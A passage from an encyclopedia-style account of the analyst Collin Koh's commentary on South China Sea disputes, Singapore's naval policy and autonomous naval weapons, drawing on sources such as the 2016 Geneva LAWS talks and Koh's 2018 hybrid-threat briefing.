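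The trade figures are decent evidence that China had not retaliated by the autumn of 2023. The investment figures are weaker evidence, because a single large project can change a quarterly share substantially and because they measure approvals rather than money spent. Koh notes in the same article that most of the investment Beijing pledged under the previous president, Rodrigo Duterte, never arrived.

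The absence of economic punishment also does not show that publicity changes what Chinese ships do. For evidence that it does, Koh relied on the Philippine coast guard, which said that its Chinese counterpart had behaved less aggressively since the exposures began, except around Second Thomas Shoal. But the Philippine coast guard was running the publicity campaign, and Second Thomas Shoal was the most dangerous place. By 1 July 2024 CNA had published a commentary by Koh headlined "The world came dangerously close to full-scale conflict in the South China Sea".

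In *Transparency Alone Won't Deter China in the South China Sea* (The Maritime Executive, October 2026), Charmaine Misalucha-Willoughby doubts that publicity deters Beijing and lists incidents from a few weeks. On 18 September a Chinese coast guard ship rammed a Philippine vessel taking fuel to fishermen. A week later Manila confirmed that Chinese ships had obstructed a supply mission to the landing ship grounded at Second Thomas Shoal, and on 8 October the Chinese coast guard fired water cannon at a mission to evacuate a soldier from the grounded ship. The Philippines counted 101 Chinese navy and coast guard ships around four disputed features, up from 56 in August.

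Misalucha-Willoughby credits the policy with rallying Filipinos and wants Manila to continue it with sharper messaging and stronger allies. An earlier Fulcrum essay, *Something Old, Something New*, also found transparency insufficient without a clear maritime strategy. Others think the policy may do harm. *China's Pushback Against the Philippines' Maritime Strategy*, published on The Runway, an Australian air force site, warns that it risks escalation and tests the credibility of America's treaty commitment to defend the Philippines. *Rough Seas, Calm Waters* (2025), published by Koh's own school, RSIS, argues that public criticism can backfire because China may harden its position to avoid losing face.

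Koh and the critics are partly answering different questions. Koh showed that a smaller country could speak up without an immediate economic penalty, and nothing in the later record contradicts that. Later events have weakened "generally successful" as a claim about deterrence. The 2026 incidents show that publicity was not enough to stop Chinese pressure, but they do not prove that it made things worse, since the pressure might have grown anyway.

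### The collision at Scarborough Shoal

On 11 August 2025 two Chinese ships collided within 10 nautical miles of Scarborough Shoal, which China seized in 2012. Coast guard ship 3104 drove its bow into the side of the navy destroyer Guilin, according to The Tribune's *China gets recklessly violent in the South China Sea*. The impact crushed the bow, where several coast guard crew members had been standing shortly before. The Philippines released footage of the collision.

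Koh argued in a CNA commentary of 22 August that the "embarrassing" collision had "done more than physical damage", as the headline put it. Koh's comments to reporters suggest that this might include the effect on the Communist Party leadership, which Koh believed the event had "shocked". *China experts weigh in on 'news blackout' of Scarborough collision*, the Inquirer report that gives this view, also describes Beijing's efforts to keep the news from its own public. In OODA Loop's *How South China Sea collision may prompt Beijing to rethink coastguard*, Koh expected the Chinese navy and coast guard to review the collision and find ways to coordinate better.

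In a story that Egypt Independent carried, Koh also told a reporter that using the destroyer was "overkill" for what was essentially law enforcement. The 2019 book makes the same point about unsuitable warships. The Guilin carries missiles for shooting down aircraft and striking ships and land targets hundreds of miles away. The other ship, 3104, is in coast guard service but also has a warship design, the Type 056 corvette.

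Better coordination would make another accident less likely, but it might not make the shoal safer for Filipinos. Fulcrum's *Scarborough Shoal incident might raise tensions* points out that a warship can do far more damage by ramming than a coast guard cutter can, so regular joint operations would put the region's coast guards at a clear disadvantage. Marcos said in 2024 that the death of a Philippine coast guard member in such an incident would cross a "red line". Two days after the collision, the American destroyer USS Higgins sailed near the shoal to assert freedom of navigation.

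### Vietnam's quieter build-up

While China confronted the Philippines, it left Vietnam largely alone, even though Vietnam was rapidly enlarging the reefs it holds in the Spratly Islands. Larger islands give Vietnam room for anti-ship artillery, rockets and radar. According to *The Ripple Effects of Vietnam's Island-Building in the South China Sea*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Beijing did little more in public than mildly restate its claim. Koh discussed this restraint in *Why China has said little about Vietnam's South China Sea build-up*, which CNA published on 30 September 2025.

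Vietnam asserts itself at sea but tends to keep its disputes quiet. In November 2024 Koh told a reporter that the country has its own smaller version of China's navy, coast guard and militia (The Star, *Vietnam pursues ties with Beijing while steadily fortifying South China Sea positions*, 2024). When the prime minister visited coast guard headquarters during a stand-off in July 2019, state media did not mention the dispute. Koh said at the time that Hanoi was clearly muting the issue (RSIS, *China and Vietnam Tread Softly in South China Sea over Latest Dispute*, 2019).

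Regular clashes between the Chinese and Philippine coast guards resumed in 2022, according to RSIS's paper on China's varied approaches, and Manila began its publicity campaign only in February 2023. Chinese harassment may therefore have prompted the publicity, rather than the other way round, so the record does not clearly show that silence works better. The Philippines is also an American ally seeking foreign support, so it has more to gain from publicity. CSIS offers a simpler explanation for part of the difference, that China's coast guard and militia were busy with the Philippines.

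### Singapore's patrol vessels and its straits

Singapore has no claim in the South China Sea, and its problem is closer to ordinary policing. Koh wrote the Singapore chapter in both the brief and the book. Bueger found the book's version more optimistic than the neighbouring chapters, since Koh argues that Singapore's agencies have learned to coordinate well under the navy's leadership. Bueger suspects that the small size of Singapore's waters is part of the reason, and Indonesia could hardly copy the arrangement across an archipelago.

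In the October 2026 commentary on Singapore's new offshore patrol vessels, Koh argued that the ships are valuable because they allow "calibrated responses" to less conventional threats. A navy that owns only frigates has to choose between sending too much force and sending none. CNA's *Not every maritime threat needs a warship* (2026), a news report from later that month, describes the same gap, with threats ranging from terrorism to drones that fit neither law enforcement nor conventional war. The argument follows from the 2019 book, except that Singapore is adapting navy ships to work that other countries give to their coast guards. This is less provocative in waters with few territorial disputes than it would be at Scarborough Shoal.

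Koh, Thomas Lim and Eric Ang published the commentary on shipping lanes, *Comparing the Straits of Malacca and Singapore to Hormuz is a fallacy*, on 11 June 2026. Their claim holds in at least one respect, because ships can avoid Malacca by taking a longer route through Indonesia's Sunda or Lombok straits, whereas Hormuz is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. Closing the Malacca route would still be expensive, and Singapore would be affected first because its economy depends on its port.

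### Where Koh publishes

Koh's early commentary appeared mostly in two online magazines. RSIS lists 29 of his articles in The Diplomat, 25 of them from 2014 to 2017, and 17 in The National Interest from 2015 to 2018. The two magazines published 16 of these in 2016. Many of the articles were about equipment, such as North Korea's submarines, China's aircraft carriers and Vietnam's plans for a bigger navy.

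CNA ran five commentaries by Koh in 2017 and has published Koh regularly again since July 2024. The other recent venues are mostly policy outlets, including East Asia Forum, the Prospect Foundation in Taipei and the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. For Poland's Instytut Boyma, Koh wrote about how Europe could help "crowdsource" maritime domain awareness in the South China Sea, meaning knowledge of which ships are where and what they are doing. The subjects have also shifted. Koh wrote "Narrative-Building Trumps Island-Building for Beijing in Sandy Cay" for the Prospect Foundation in June 2025 and "Keeping the Scarborough Shoal discourse alive" for WPS Dispatch in July 2026. Both titles concern the contest over what the public hears, which hardly featured in the headlines of 2014.

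The RSIS list understates how much Koh wrote in between. It has only two op-eds from November 2018 to the end of 2023 and omits the Fulcrum article. It shows two signed pieces in the South China Morning Post, but the newspaper's page for Koh has thirteen, including a reprint of the Fulcrum article.

The same newspaper also quotes Koh in its news stories, and these quotations deserve different weight from Koh's op-eds. RSIS's media log distinguishes the two, labelling *No China Backlash, So Far* an op-ed by Koh but recording that Koh "was quoted" in *Nation set for long game with Manila*. A signed article has room for figures, qualifications and a conclusion, while a quotation is a sentence or two that a reporter picked from a longer conversation, often within hours of an incident. "Overkill" fairly summarises one opinion about one destroyer, but it is too little evidence for a theory of Chinese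 strategy.

Koh also comments on X as @CollinSLKoh. The account is marked as personal, so its posts are Koh's own views and not those of RSIS.

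## Work on unmanned and autonomous naval systems

Koh has written far less about uncrewed vessels than about warships and coast guards. As of July 2026, RSIS listed one publication by Koh on autonomous weapons, a 2017 book chapter. Koh's other work on these systems consists mainly of a 2018 conference briefing and occasional comments to reporters.

Many of the vessels called drones have no crew aboard but are steered by a person elsewhere, who also decides when to fire if they are armed. An autonomous vessel does some of this itself, but it is not necessarily a weapon, since it may only navigate a survey route. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though governments disagree about the definition.

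### The Geneva meeting of 2016

The 2017 chapter began as a talk to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva. They were there from 11 to 15 April 2016 for their third informal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), chaired by the German ambassador Michael Biontino. The meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In *Report on Activities* (2016), Mary Wareham counted 94 countries and 34 invited experts at the meeting. She coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a ban.

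Most speakers who addressed the question agreed that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) did not yet exist, but they had not agreed on what would count as one. The United States defined them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without an operator intervening. Switzerland preferred a definition based on tasks, which included any weapon that takes over, even partly, work governed by the laws of war. In *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, Acheson (2016) accused some governments of choosing definitions so futuristic that they would never affect a real weapon. Acheson, who favours a ban, pointed to Israel's Harpy drone as a sign that LAWS were not so distant.

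Koh spoke on the last morning, in the second of two sessions on security. The programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the session's themes as the risk that LAWS would spread, including to terrorists, and the weapons' military value and risks in different settings, such as regional conflicts and homeland defence. Jai Galliott, an Australian academic on the same panel, argued that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon even if they take no part in the decision to use lethal force. John Borrie, of the UN's disarmament research institute, spoke about accidents and other unintended risks.

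Koh discussed autonomous weapons at sea in the Asia-Pacific. According to Wareham's one-sentence summary, he found that their high cost put them out of reach of most nations. That cost would probably limit how widely the weapons spread, but it offers less reassurance about arms races, which need only two countries that can afford them. Two speakers had warned of or touched on arms races the afternoon before.

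In the discussion afterwards, Canada asked whether it matters if lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) operate in the air, on land or at sea. The open sea has fewer civilians than a city, so attacking only military targets should be easier there. But Southeast Asia's straits are crowded with merchant ships, and in its disputed fishing grounds militia crews look much like ordinary fishermen. India's delegate saw a strong tendency towards escalation if evenly matched opponents used LAWS against each other.

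In a doctoral thesis on how Southeast Asian states might respond to autonomous weapons, Wyatt (2020) notes that Koh was speaking in a personal capacity. Singapore had not joined the CCW at the time, and as of mid-2019 it had not said publicly whether it considered LAWS permissible or supported a ban. The talk therefore does not indicate Singapore's policy. The Philippines was the only Southeast Asian government to make its first statement on the subject that week, and it asked states to consider whether to ban or regulate these weapons.

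The German foreign office published the talk as *LAWS in the Maritime Domain: An Asia-Pacific Scenario* (Koh, 2017), a 16-page chapter in a volume of the experts' papers edited by Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann. Delegates may have seen the papers earlier, since UNODA lists a German document with the volume's title among those for the treaty's December 2016 review conference.

### What became of the talks

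The April meeting recommended a formal Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS. The review conference set one up and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). Acheson had called the proposed mandate unambitious because it asked the group only for "possible recommendations on options".

By December 2025 the group had a working definition, but states had not decided whether to negotiate a treaty. The UN secretary-general wanted a binding one by 2026. According to an RSIS commentary by Mei Ching Liu, four Southeast Asian countries had full rights in the talks: Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore, which joined the CCW in 2023. The Philippines supported a binding agreement, while Singapore had backed a joint statement that did not call for negotiations.

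### Who can afford autonomous weapons

Whether Koh's point about cost still holds depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The group's working definition covers weapons that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. Liu notes in the RSIS commentary that this could include the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, such as the Palma system on Vietnamese frigates. On that reading, at least one Southeast Asian navy already owns autonomous weapons. An uncrewed warship that can patrol for weeks and choose what to attack would cost far more than these guns.

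Some figures support Koh's view of the more expensive unmanned systems. According to Wyatt, the US defence department spent $9.6 billion on research and development of unmanned technology in 2018, more than Indonesia's entire defence budget that year. No Southeast Asian country could match that spending.

Wyatt doubts that it would need to. Much of the underlying technology also has civilian uses, and operating it takes less skill than running an aircraft carrier. A smaller state can add autonomy to its existing equipment gradually, and it usually wants to deter a particular neighbour, not match a great power. Wyatt even counts cost as a reason for Singapore to buy such systems rather than advanced crewed ones, which are more expensive.

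The two positions are compatible if Koh meant the most capable systems. As a general claim about autonomous weapons, "out of reach of most nations" now looks too strong, and it was always likely to become outdated because sensors and computing tend to get cheaper.

Singapore has moved gradually towards autonomous systems. Its navy first deployed the Protector, an Israeli-designed uncrewed boat, in 2005 and has upgraded it since. Wyatt classes the Protector as remotely operated, so it is not an autonomous weapon. In 2015 the defence minister linked autonomous systems to the next generation of the armed forces, and in 2017 Singapore announced another $32 million a year for new laboratories working on autonomy, data analysis and artificial intelligence. Wyatt cites Koh's speaking notes from Geneva as evidence that senior civilian officials had publicly expressed interest in autonomous weapons.

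Wyatt thinks that because Singapore prefers not to alarm its neighbours, it is unlikely to buy lethal or offensive autonomous systems unless a rival does so first. Semi-autonomous or human-supervised systems suit its habits better. They can patrol against pirates as well as help to deter an attack.

In the thesis, Wyatt also predicts that if either Singapore or Indonesia tried to adopt autonomous weapons, the other would reflexively do the same, a judgement borrowed from a 2016 paper by Barry Desker and Richard Bitzinger. This bears on Koh's main argument about navies, because he looked for that pattern in submarine purchases and mostly did not find it.

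Autonomous systems might turn out differently from submarines, which take years to order and build, leaving time for budgets to shrink and governments to change. A navy could respond to a neighbour's cheap uncrewed boats much sooner, so evidence from submarines may not apply to them. This is a guess about weapons that neither country had adopted when Wyatt wrote.

### The 2018 briefing on hybrid threats

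On 4 June 2018, Koh briefed a security policy conference of the ASEAN Regional Forum, where ASEAN members discuss security with other governments. He discussed extremists and criminals, whereas the concern in Geneva was mostly about what states might build. His slides, *Disruptive Innovation and Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (Koh, 2018), deal with "hybrid threats", which mix military and civilian means.

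Koh began with existing dangers, including naval mines, small armed boats in narrow waters, damage to undersea communications cables, and false satellite-navigation signals that could mislead ships. Mines have long suited the weaker side because they can damage an advanced warship badly enough to end its mission without sinking it.

Two newer technologies increase the number of people who can use force. One is additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. Sales of metal-printing systems rose by nearly 80 per cent, from 983 in 2016 to 1,768 in 2017. Koh argued that if extremist groups could make what they now have to buy, police and intelligence agencies would have fewer transactions to trace. He also quoted a warning from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that 3D printing would weaken states' control over arms.

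The other technology is unmanned systems. Koh's examples came from outside navies: an underwater vehicle that students at McGill University in Canada built, a Johns Hopkins University drone that can start underwater and fly, and a company's prototype that works in swarms for ocean surveys and defence.

These examples are good evidence that the technology had spread to universities and small firms, but weaker evidence about extremists. The McGill project recruited about 100 students and took most of an academic year, and the result had a top speed of 1.5 knots, slower than a person walks. The sales figure does not show who bought the printers. A small group with no engineers would have had a much harder time in 2018 than the slides might suggest, although ready-made equipment gets cheaper and needs less skill every year.

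In the world wars, navies disguised armed ships as harmless merchant vessels to trap submarines. Koh suggested that attackers could now reverse the tactic, using cheap unmanned systems and hiding among the region's dense civilian traffic. Fishing militias already exploit similar doubt, but in these attacks it would extend to both who the attacker was and how a government could respond.

None of this requires autonomy in the sense discussed at the Geneva talks, since a person could be in control throughout. A treaty on LAWS would therefore not cover most of it. The briefing also qualifies the 2016 finding on cost, because high prices may limit the most advanced weapons to a few navies, but cruder ones may be cheap enough to spread much more widely.

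Koh's remedies were mostly about cooperation:

- Governments and companies would regulate the technology together. Printers have legitimate uses and sell worldwide, including on the black market, so Koh expected controls by a single country to fail.
- Agencies would share more information about what is happening at sea, and would include those that work on land.
- Multilateral exercises would become more complex and involve more kinds of participants.
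- A regional "fusion cell" would collect reports of unusual behaviour at sea, analyse them and share its assessments, so that all governments in the region worked from one picture of the threat.

Koh wanted to build on existing bodies, including the forum, the meetings between ASEAN defence ministers and their partners, and the Information Fusion Centre in Singapore. This was sensible because a new organisation would have taken years to negotiate.

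The fusion cell would look for ships that behave oddly, so it could miss the kind of attacker Koh describes, who would hide in traffic and try to behave like everyone else. The agencies on land are therefore more important than their place in the list implies, because they have a better chance of noticing a plot before anything leaves port. Their work would be harder if printing removed the purchases they watch for. Governments that distrust one another about submarines may also withhold what they know about ports and smuggling. The slides give no costs and do not rank the measures, so they are best read as an agenda for officials to work on.

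### Underwater drones in the South China Sea

Koh's comments on real systems have mostly been about unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs). On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American UUV about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The United States said the vehicle had been operating lawfully in international waters, and China returned it five days later.

Koh called China's seizure of the US drone "unprecedented" and described it as China's way of telling the Americans not to rely on unmanned systems for military surveillance there, according to RSIS's *China looks to build up underwater defences following seizure of US drone* (2017). But he also thought that local commanders might have acted without a plan from Beijing. A warning to Washington would normally come from the top, but both readings could be true if a commander acted first and Beijing then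 let the seizure stand as a warning. Beijing played the incident down and returned the vehicle quickly, which suggests that it did not want to press the warning very hard.

The seizure probably seemed less risky because the UUV had no crew, since taking a crewed vessel would have meant detaining American sailors. CUES also depends on exchanges between crews, which a UUV cannot take part in, so the code suits such encounters poorly even when both navies have adopted it.

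In January 2017 Koh said that Vietnam had usable surveillance equipment above the surface but lacked China's sophistication below it, and that the other claimants were further behind, still relying on aircraft and ships. He described the spread of new technology in the South China Sea as "uneven" in RSIS's *Beijing Takes Pivotal Technology Lead in South China Sea* (2017). This is consistent with the Geneva talk, although surveillance drones differ from weapons that choose their own targets. The unevenness also means that the weaker claimants might not know what was passing beneath them. The Philippines said that it had been unaware of the December seizure, which took place 93 kilometres from its coast.

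China showed a large unmanned underwater vehicle at its national day celebrations on 1 October 2019. It appeared to be in the same class as vehicles that the United States and Britain were developing. Koh took it as a sign that China had been paying close attention to anti-submarine warfare. RSIS listed his comment in March 2020 under the headline *Yes China Does Have Robot Submarines and They're Ready for Battle* (RSIS, 2020).

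Koh's comment is more careful than the headline. A parade can show that a vehicle exists and roughly how big it is, but not how well it navigates, whether it carries weapons or how autonomous it is. Radio travels poorly through seawater, so a large UUV on a long mission would need considerable autonomy just to navigate, but that would not make it a LAWS. Such a vehicle might hunt submarines, but it might also do surveys or surveillance.

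If China uses large UUVs to look for submarines, the additional searchers would increase the risk, raised by SIPRI, that the search for ordinary submarines could endanger those carrying nuclear missiles. Koh's 2025 proposal to manage underwater space so that submarines do not collide would also have to cover uncrewed vehicles, whose owners may be even less willing than submarine operators to reveal where they are.
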